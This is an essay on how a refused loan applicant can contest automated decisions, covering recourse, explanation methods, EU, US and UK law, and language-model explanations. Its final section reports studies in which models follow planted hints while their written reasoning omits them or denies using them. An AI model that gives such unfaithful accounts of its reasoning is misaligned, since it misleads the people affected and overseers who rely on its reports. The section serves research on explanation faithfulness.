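Researchers usually treat recourse as a search. The program looks for the change with the lowest cost, subject to two conditions:

score after the change ≥ 0, and the applicant can make the change

The second condition excludes fixed inputs. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a job applicant that she would have got an interview if she had been three years younger. Some inputs, such as age, can change in only one direction. An applicant has no recourse if no change within her power would reverse the decision.

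The difficulty assigned to a change should reflect the effort it takes, which differs from person to person. As Rudin objected, the bank does not know how much effort that is. Ana's options under the network were to earn 3 thousand more, owe 1 thousand less or stay in her job for another 0.6 years.

These options also affect one another. Karimi and colleagues, as described by Huang and Grote, point out that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different but not how to bring it about. If Ana gets her raise to 31 thousand by moving to another employer, her time in the job falls to zero and her score becomes 1.9 − 2.4 = −0.5, which is worse than before. She would need to earn 36 thousand in the new job to be approved. If she stays instead, she might take a year to pay off 1 thousand, but the network would approve her after about seven months even if she paid off nothing. Karimi and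 colleagues therefore search for the easiest action instead of the nearest approved applicant, using a causal model of how a change in one input affects the others. The bank would have to build that model, and the quality of its advice would depend on the model's accuracy.

The bank may also replace its model before Ana reapplies. If she cuts her debts to 11 thousand and the bank has switched from the network to any of its other three models, it will refuse her again. All four models would approve her if she cut her debts to 10 thousand. A safety margin like this makes advice more likely to stay valid, but the applicant has to do more to follow it. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would put the burden of changing models on the bank.

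Ana might also reach the target without becoming more likely to repay, for example by moving a loan into her sister's name. Freiesleben and colleagues would not count this as successful recourse, because the bank would approve her application but she might not repay. Vredenburgh would have the bank explain what generally helps people to repay, since advice about the inputs alone encourages people to game them. Huang and Grote note that institutions can also use recourse advice to steer people's financial or educational choices, which some consider paternalistic.

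### What makes a refusal wrong

To contest the refusal, Ana has to say in what sense it was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues define two senses, both based on the bank's own standards. A decision is normatively correct if it matches what the bank cares about, which is whether she would repay. It is epistemically correct if the true probability of repayment, given her true figures, supports it at the level of risk the bank has chosen to accept.

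Suppose the bank approves people whose chance of repaying is above 70 per cent. If 60 per cent of applicants with Ana's figures would repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively incorrect if she is one of those who would repay. If 80 per cent would repay but the network estimates 65 per cent, the refusal is epistemically incorrect too, because the bank has broken its own rule. Ana can then challenge the refusal without arguing that the 70 per cent threshold is too strict.

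### Why explanation methods reveal only nearby errors

Many researchers have assumed that explanations will help people contest decisions by revealing conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this with three common-sense rules: similar people should get the same decision, a change for the better should not hurt an applicant, and certain facts are reason enough for a decision.

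In a set of German loan records, a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight. It makes little sense that asking for slightly more money should win approval, so the tree is probably wrong somewhere, but the mistake might be the approval at 1,382 marks rather than the refusal at 1,344. The tree was a poor model in any case. It was 16 questions deep and correct on 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct on about 70 per cent.

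Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial model that has a 50 per cent approval threshold and doubles every true probability of repayment below it. An applicant with a 20 per cent chance of repaying gets an estimate of 40 per cent and is refused. A similar applicant with a 26 per cent chance gets an estimate of 52 per cent and is approved. A counterfactual would reveal that the model treats these two similar people differently, but given their true chances of repaying, both should have been refused.

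When the true probability is above 50 per cent, the same model's estimates fall as that probability rises. Someone with a 60 per cent chance gets an estimate of 80 per cent, and someone with a 65 per cent chance gets 70 per cent. LIME would correctly show the estimate moving in the wrong direction, but both people should be approved and both are. LIME therefore reveals even less than the counterfactual did, because a wrong estimate may not lead to a wrong decision.

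The Anchors method looks for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision among similar applicants. It might show that a bank refuses nearly everyone who asks for a long loan, including people with large savings whom a sensible lender would approve. This would be evidence that the bank wrongly refuses some savers, but if Ana has no savings, the bank may have been right to refuse her.

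All three inferences also depend on the common-sense rule being correct. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, however similar they are otherwise. Applicants with very high incomes may have irregular self-employment, and so a greater risk of default.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence about the applicant's own case. One is disagreement among equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and 60 refuse Ana while 40 approve her. At least 40 per cent of the models the bank might have used are then wrong about her, since 60 are wrong if she should be approved and 40 are wrong if she should be refused.

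This shows that the bank's data do not settle her case, which is a good reason for a person to look at it again. It is a weaker reason to approve her, since most of the models rejected her application. Even if all 100 models agreed, the bank could still be wrong, because they could share a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell each applicant how the models split and to draw the models at random, which would make it harder to select ones that agree.

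A refusal based on incorrect figures is a simpler case. Suppose the bank had counted a loan of 2 thousand that Ana had already repaid. With her debts corrected to 10 thousand, her score would be 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the network would approve her. The bank would have to doubt its own model to keep refusing her. Ana needs to see her recorded figures to find such a mistake, and to run the corrected figures through the model to learn whether the mistake changed the decision.

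The third kind is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model does not use, such as a promotion that starts next month. The bank's network has no input for it, but a human decision-maker could take it into account. Ana therefore has to make the case for it, and the bank has to judge how much the promotion improves her chance of repaying.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that decisions based on more facts contain no more mistakes on average, if the probabilities are correct. This is true for an approval threshold of 50 per cent but can fail for others. Suppose the bank's threshold is 70 per cent and everyone in a group has a 75 per cent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and is wrong about 25 per cent. A new fact then divides the group into equal halves with chances of 90 and 60 per cent. The bank still approves the first half but now refuses the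 second. It is wrong about 10 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second, or 35 per cent overall. The new policy may still suit the bank, since a threshold of 70 per cent implies that a bad loan costs it more than a missed good one, but more applicants will have a genuine complaint.

### From a suspicion to a review

Huang and Grote judge counterfactuals less severely, partly because they set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the applicant can obtain evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, the odd result for the German borrower might be useful, since it could justify asking someone to check the file.

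They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If an employer's model would have offered someone an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has strong grounds for a complaint, even if race was not the main reason or a smaller change would also have worked. But this counterfactual is useless for recourse because he cannot change his race. A single explanation may therefore not serve both to reveal discrimination and to provide recourse.

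Sending rejected applicants every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. This shows up only when both characteristics are changed together. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that the employer should not use, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

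Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm, for example, could have asked what would have happened with a better personality score. The number is limited because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. However, applicants may not know what to ask. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, probably because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern may not apply to him. To object, he has to know how both his diet and his disorder affect iron levels. Huang and Grote therefore recommend caseworkers who know the model and earlier disputes. They accept that counterfactuals would then require far more resources than their supporters hoped.

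Querying the model is an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for the applicant. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing the applicant her record would be simpler and would let her check every figure.

### How people judge the fairness of a decision

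People can accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations affect how fair people think the process is when a decision is automated. Their three studies, in the laboratory and online, used invented cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Every case ended badly for the person. The explanations took different forms, such as a list of how much each input had counted or a description of the most similar past case.

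The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles. When they saw the same style repeatedly, differences between the cases hid any effect it had. Ana would receive one letter in one style, so the second result is closer to her situation. Participants also objected to things that a different style would not fix, such as the indignity of being judged by a machine or the use of generalisations about other people.

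Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, found larger differences between styles of explanation. They showed four styles to more than 160 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants considered some styles inherently less fair, while others increased their confidence in the algorithm's fairness. Which style best exposed a problem depended on whether the whole model was unfair or had treated a particular case inconsistently. Participants' existing views about algorithms also affected their reactions. A bank could therefore make its model look fairer by choosing a style that hides the model's fault.

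An explanation given to one person is also limited evidence of whether a system treats a group fairly. Huang and Grote note that a model can perform equally well for men and women and still treat one woman worse because of her sex. Her case alone cannot show that the model disadvantages women in general. Detecting a pattern takes many cases, which is one reason Vredenburgh wants free experts who hear from many applicants.

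### Trust in decisions that may be wrong

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) reports the results on seven-point scales.

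| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute much of the effect to participants feeling that the court treated them with more respect when they received an explanation. This feeling accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. A court may reasonably want people to feel respected. But a general explanation of how the AI works does not show whether the AI was right in a particular case, and such explanations reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explanations of the recommendation did.

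Fewer appeals are a benefit when the rulings were fair, but dropping an appeal harms a person who was wrongly refused. The reported averages combine these groups, so they show that explanations increase trust in unwelcome rulings, but not whether they increase trust in mistaken ones. Binns and colleagues had warned that a style of explanation might make a decision seem more just by exploiting cognitive biases. Researchers could test for this by planting an error in some explanations, such as a debt the person has already repaid, and counting how many people notice it and appeal.

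## What the law requires an explanation of an automated decision to contain

The law determines what the bank has to tell Ana. In the European Union, her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and from a newer directive on consumer credit. Legal scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court answered that question in 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract.

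### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her credit standing too poor. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the details were a trade secret.

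The company lost in 2019. By then it had told CK a score and said that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay ten euros a month. The city of Vienna nevertheless decided that the company had told her enough and declined to enforce the ruling, so CK took the city to court.

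The Vienna court asked an expert to help decide exactly what the company should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Ranges with fixed values are typical of a points-based scorecard, so the model the company kept secret may have been a readable one.

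### What the Court of Justice required

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that this gives them a right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it produced. Recital 71, in the GDPR's introduction, already mentioned an explanation, but recitals only guide the reading of the binding articles. The Court relied on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision under Article 22 without understanding the reasons for it.

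The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not be enough.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the system used them.

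The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far her data would have had to differ for the result to change, but they left that decision to the Vienna court. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges did not use the term. Such an explanation may satisfy the law and still reveal little about whether a refusal was a mistake, as Freiesleben and colleagues' examples showed.

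A different part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their recorded data. Ana should ask for this copy as well as the explanation, so that she can check her data.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket rule. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal protected information about other people.

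*Dun & Bradstreet*, a commentary on the case, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest decisions. It objects that the judges ruled out disclosing in-depth technical information and made the weighing of interests burdensome. The second objection is stronger, because more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in CK's favour and the 2025 judgment, and few people would fight so long over a phone contract. As for the first, the judgment rejects a formula as a substitute for an explanation, but it does not stop a company from providing both.

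### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator refused CK based on a score that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated. If a score did not count as a decision, Dun & Bradstreet could reply that it had made no decision, and the phone operator might not know how the score worked.

The Court of Justice had dealt with this problem in an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The Court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the bank gives it a determining role in granting credit, according to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary website, the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks drew strongly on the scores and that a poor one nearly always led to a refusal.

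Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and involve no human, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person speak to a human, give their view and contest the decision.

Ana's case is less clear than CK's, because the bank's model only recommends a refusal and a loan officer handles the application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines from European data protection authorities that require human involvement to be more than "a token review". If the officer approves every recommendation in seconds, Article 22 probably still covers Ana's refusal. It might not if the officer weighs each case, and her right to an explanation under the GDPR would then be uncertain.

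### The credit directive and the AI Act

Two newer laws cover some decisions in which a human takes part.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Those with significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | Meaningful information about the logic, and about the significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, the risks and the effect on the decision; a chance to give her own view; a review |
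| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on most of the high-risk AI systems in the Act's Annex III, if the person considers the significant effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive suits Ana best, because it applies even if an officer made the final decision. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). A directive instructs governments to pass laws, so Ana would rely on the law her own country passed. The text published by the Council of the European Union also requires the bank to tell her of the refusal without delay, and to tell her that it processed her data automatically and how she can contest the decision. If the refusal was based on a search of a credit database, the bank must tell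 her what the search found, which database it used and what categories of data it considered.

The directive also limits what data the model may use. The bank has to assess Ana's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. Two of her three inputs are clearly financial. The third, her time in the job, is perhaps less clearly so, but the bank could defend it as evidence of how secure her income is.

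In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) welcomes the directive's wider reach but finds its content vague. The "logic" of an assessment could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. The Court of Justice's ruling should help clarify the term because the two laws use similar wording, but the ruling interpreted only the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only to the extent that no other EU law already does. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. It could matter more to someone like Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected because of a personality test, since Annex III also includes recruitment. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the right is essential for holding companies to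 account and obtaining redress.

Whether people can use Article 86 yet is less certain. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July, the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* identifies the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have kept its original date. A company could still argue that no system formally counts as high-risk until the postponed sections apply, because they contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A court would have to settle this.

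### Three letters to Ana

Suppose that Ana asks for an explanation and the bank tries to meet the Court of Justice's standard with each of its models.

If the bank used its four-question tree, the letter could read: "We used your income and debts. We refuse applicants who earn less than 30 thousand and owe more than 10 thousand." This is short and describes the rule the bank applied. It could still mislead her, because a raise would help only if she had also spent two years in the job. The bank should add this condition, even though its model is readable.

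The kernel machine's decision is harder to explain. Its exact calculation compares Ana with three earlier customers, and a letter setting it out would contain a formula few applicants could follow. The letter could also reveal that someone who earned 27 thousand and owed 13 thousand had defaulted, which might identify that customer. The bank would have to submit any such protected data to an authority or a court before Ana could see it.

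A counterfactual such as "With debts of 10.8 thousand, we would have approved you" avoids both problems. But if the bank also explains how a different income would have changed the result, it has to admit that the machine would have approved Ana at 29 thousand and at 22 thousand. If the bank mentioned only the higher figure, it would hide a fault that she could use to contest the decision.

For the neural network, the bank could write: "We used your income, debts and time in your job. We would have approved you if your income had been 31 thousand, your debts had been 11 thousand, or you had been in your job about seven months longer, with your other figures unchanged." Every statement is true, and the bank can find these thresholds by rerunning the network, however large it is. The letter closely follows the court's hint, but a strict judge might still find that three thresholds describe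 the result and not the principles behind it.

### How courts and regulators have applied the European rules

In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikos and Ausloos (2024) studied cases from across the EU and found that it is still unsettled whom the right covers and what an explanation must contain. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weight a system gives each factor across all cases, but the Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who advises the Court of Justice, also wanted the reasons for the individual result.

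Knowing the general weights would not help Ana much, since a model might rely mostly on income overall and still refuse her because of her debts. The 2025 judgment supports the Advocate General's view, because the right it recognises extends to the result.

Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Rijo also attributes a fine of 825 million euros against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. A fine of that size would give companies a strong reason to take the article seriously. The Austrian order is the better guide to what a bank should write to a refused applicant, however, because it concerns the explanation rather than how a company makes decisions.

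### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9), a lender must state the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

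The reasons can still be brief. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" would be enough, although Ana would not learn from it how much longer to wait.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender using a scoring system to choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

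Suppose the bank used its linear support vector machine, which gives Ana 2.8 points for income, −2.4 for debts and 0.3 for time in her job.

| | Income | Debts | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 2.8 | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 2.6 | −2.4 | 0.9 |
| Average of all applicants | 3.3 | −1.6 | 0.9 |

Ana falls short only on her time in the job when compared with people who only just passed, but she falls furthest short on debts when compared with all applicants. The lender may give either as her main reason, so the reason she receives depends on which comparison the lender chooses, even if the model is fully readable. SHAP values similarly depend on the choice of baseline.

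The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once applied these rules to complex algorithms. In a 2022 circular, it warned lenders that they could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders may be unable to validate them for less interpretable models. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a standard form if it was not the actual reason.

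The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) report in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The duty in Regulation B remains, so a lender that gives a false reason still breaks the regulation. But the withdrawal removed the clearest official warning that an attribution method might not find the true reason. Some states are adding their own rules, and new ones in California and Colorado will apply from 1 January 2027.

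### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the part about automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that companies may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved. The safeguards include giving the person information about the decision and letting her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

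If Ana lived in Britain, she would therefore keep most of her ways to object, but the bank would no longer need one of the EU's three exceptions to automate her refusal. British courts may consider the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment, but they do not have to follow it, so a bank could argue for a less demanding explanation.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, describes the current law as patchy and confused. The committee warns that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and that when a system is opaque, the reasons for its results are unclear. To strengthen protection, it recommends a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. These recommendations to the government give refused applicants no new rights.

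### Whether legal explanations help anyone

Górski calls explanations that merely comply with the law a "regulatory fiction". Developers created methods such as LIME and SHAP to improve their models, and customers can do little with the results. Górski wants the law to require a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant rules and connects them by an argument. Just as a judge must give reasons for accepting an expert's opinion, a bank should give reasons for relying on a score.

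In Ana's case, the bank might write that her debts equal 43 per cent of her yearly income, that its policy treats this as too much for someone new to a job, and that such customers have often defaulted. She could dispute any of these claims. Such an explanation would answer Krishnan's complaint that tracing a calculation does not show whether the bank had good grounds to refuse her.

The bank could write a convincing justification for a decision that its model reached on other grounds. Górski separates how a system reaches a result from how an institution defends it, which would allow this. The Court of Justice's requirement to explain what the company actually did gives Ana some protection against this, so a justification should accompany a faithful explanation, not replace it. Górski's evidence about confused readers comes largely from lawyers who saw text with the important passages highlighted,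 so we can infer little from it about how loan applicants would cope with a plain sentence about their debts.

A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research on law and explanation methods fails to bring the two fields together, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law. It found that different areas require different properties and that existing methods fall short, particularly on correctness. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their properties meet the AI Act's requirements. A bank can use such a ranking to help choose a method, but not to establish that a particular explanation is true.

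*An Uninterpretable Right* argues, more pessimistically, that legal and machine reasoning differ so deeply that rights to an explanation reassure people while misleading them. This objection is serious when a bank has to turn millions of weights into reasons, but weaker against a right to know which figures the bank used and what would have changed the result, because the bank can state both exactly.

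### Whether the law favours readable models

None of these laws requires a bank to use a readable model. They regulate what the bank tells Ana, and the letter explaining the network's decision could meet the Court of Justice's standard about as well as the letter explaining the tree's. A readable model alone doesn't meet that standard. If the bank sent her only a tree with a hundred leaves, it would be giving her the kind of detailed description that the judges rejected. Górski adds that even simple models take some skill to follow.

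The law makes opaque models riskier to use. A bank that cannot explain its network is not allowed to use complexity as an excuse, and one that sends Ana the rules of a surrogate tree may be describing principles it did not apply. With a small tree, the explanation is easy to produce and certain to be faithful. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, although they used the models' readability mainly to improve the models rather than to inform customers.

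Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, suggests going further by reading the right to an explanation together with Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start. Ana might then argue that the bank should have considered, before choosing a network, how it would explain refusals. The Court of Justice did not rely on Article 25 in CK's case, so future courts would have to decide whether to accept this argument.

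These provisions also contain nothing like Rudin's milder proposal, which would require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The bank can therefore choose the network without testing whether a tree would do as well.

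## Whether language models state the real reasons for their own decisions

Ana's bank could also ask a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to decide on her application and give a reason. The model would write its reason in fluent sentences, without a separate explanation method. But the Court of Justice requires an account of what the bank actually did with her data, and the model's reason may not describe that.

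A language model calculates how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next. A program adds one of them to the text and runs the model again. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of prediction as the main theme of language models since the 1980s. Suppose that, given Ana's application, the model assigns "refuse" a probability of 80 per cent and "approve" 20 per cent, and the program picks "refuse". To produce a reason, the model continues a text that now ends with "refuse, because". "Her debts are high" is a likely continuation because refusal letters often contain such phrases, regardless of what made "refuse" more likely. The model can still draw on numbers it calculated while processing the application, so the reason may carry information about the cause, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

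### Reasons that help others predict the model

Researchers test a large language model's explanations of its decisions indirectly, because nobody can look up the true cause of a decision and compare it with the stated one. One test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks used records of people, for example to predict whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second person, whose record differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

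gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer could predict 80 per cent of the bank's decisions about people like Ana without the model's reasons and 85 per cent with them, the reasons would cut the observer's errors by a quarter, giving a score of 25 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their explanations were informative on average but left most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For one model that scored 36 per cent, a perfect observer could have reached 78 per cent.

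Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one unrelated to the model's calculation. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop appeared in every family of models, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the benefit remained when the explanations came from another model with no access to the calculation.

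Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. On the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the models often failed to describe how they used relevant facts, rather than systematically hiding prejudice.

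In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a much older model, would answer variations on factual yes-or-no questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time. Even so, an explanation could leave a person much surer that they understand the model but hardly better at predicting it.

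### Reasoning written before the answer

The bank could instead tell the model to reason through the application in writing before deciding. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It can influence the decision because it comes first. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought, often in a separate section that users may not see.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. They planted cues in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In Ana's case, such a cue might be a note in her file saying that a manager expects a refusal. The model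 could follow the note but write only about her debts.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the prompt, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that the model had not relied on the reasoning. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this result came from a single family of models. Its title also suggests that the test may partly measure how easy the questions are for the model, because a model that can answer a question without reasoning will give the same answer even when the reasoning is cut short or contains mistakes.

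Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the planted-cue test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not a sign of honesty. The researchers also found that when training rewarded models in a way that made them use hints more, the hints still appeared in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. A bank that trained a model only to get decisions right could likewise end up with reasoning that leaves out what influenced those decisions.

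Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 per cent of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

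In the same experiment, a keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their working but in only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. This result matters more for Ana, because the final answer is the part that a bank would send to a customer. The figures are approximate because the rate depends on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

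*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than ordinary models did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models used a hint in the question while writing that they saw none. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

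Planted hints are also becoming less useful as a test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that newer models follow them less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores the manager's note has passed a test of robustness, but its account of Ana's debts could still be false.

### When the request for a reason changes the decision

People sometimes choose differently when they know they will have to justify their choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) looked for the same effect in 20 language models. The models chose between pairs of gambles, one of which might be a 70 per cent chance of 100 dollars. The researchers asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a short mathematical justification, and repeated each request ten times.

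Asking for a reason changed the models' choices, mostly in conversational models, which lack special training in mathematical reasoning. Asking these models for a one-sentence reason usually moved their choices towards the gamble with the higher average payout, and asking for mathematics often moved them back. In more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, choices remained stable whatever the researchers asked for.

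Suppose the bank ran a conversational model on thousands of applications without asking for reasons, then asked for a reason only when Ana complained. The second request might produce an approval. Even if the model refused her again, its reason would be for a decision made under different instructions from the first. The bank could avoid this by using the same instructions for every applicant. Ge and colleagues' experiment covered gambles rather than loans, and it did not separate the effect of explaining first from that of choosing first, so it does not show which order is safer.

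### Training a model to explain its loan decisions

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) present LEXMA, a method that trains a small language model to write private reasoning, then an explanation, and only then a decision to approve or deny a mortgage. They chose this order so that the explanation would help determine the decision instead of justifying it afterwards.

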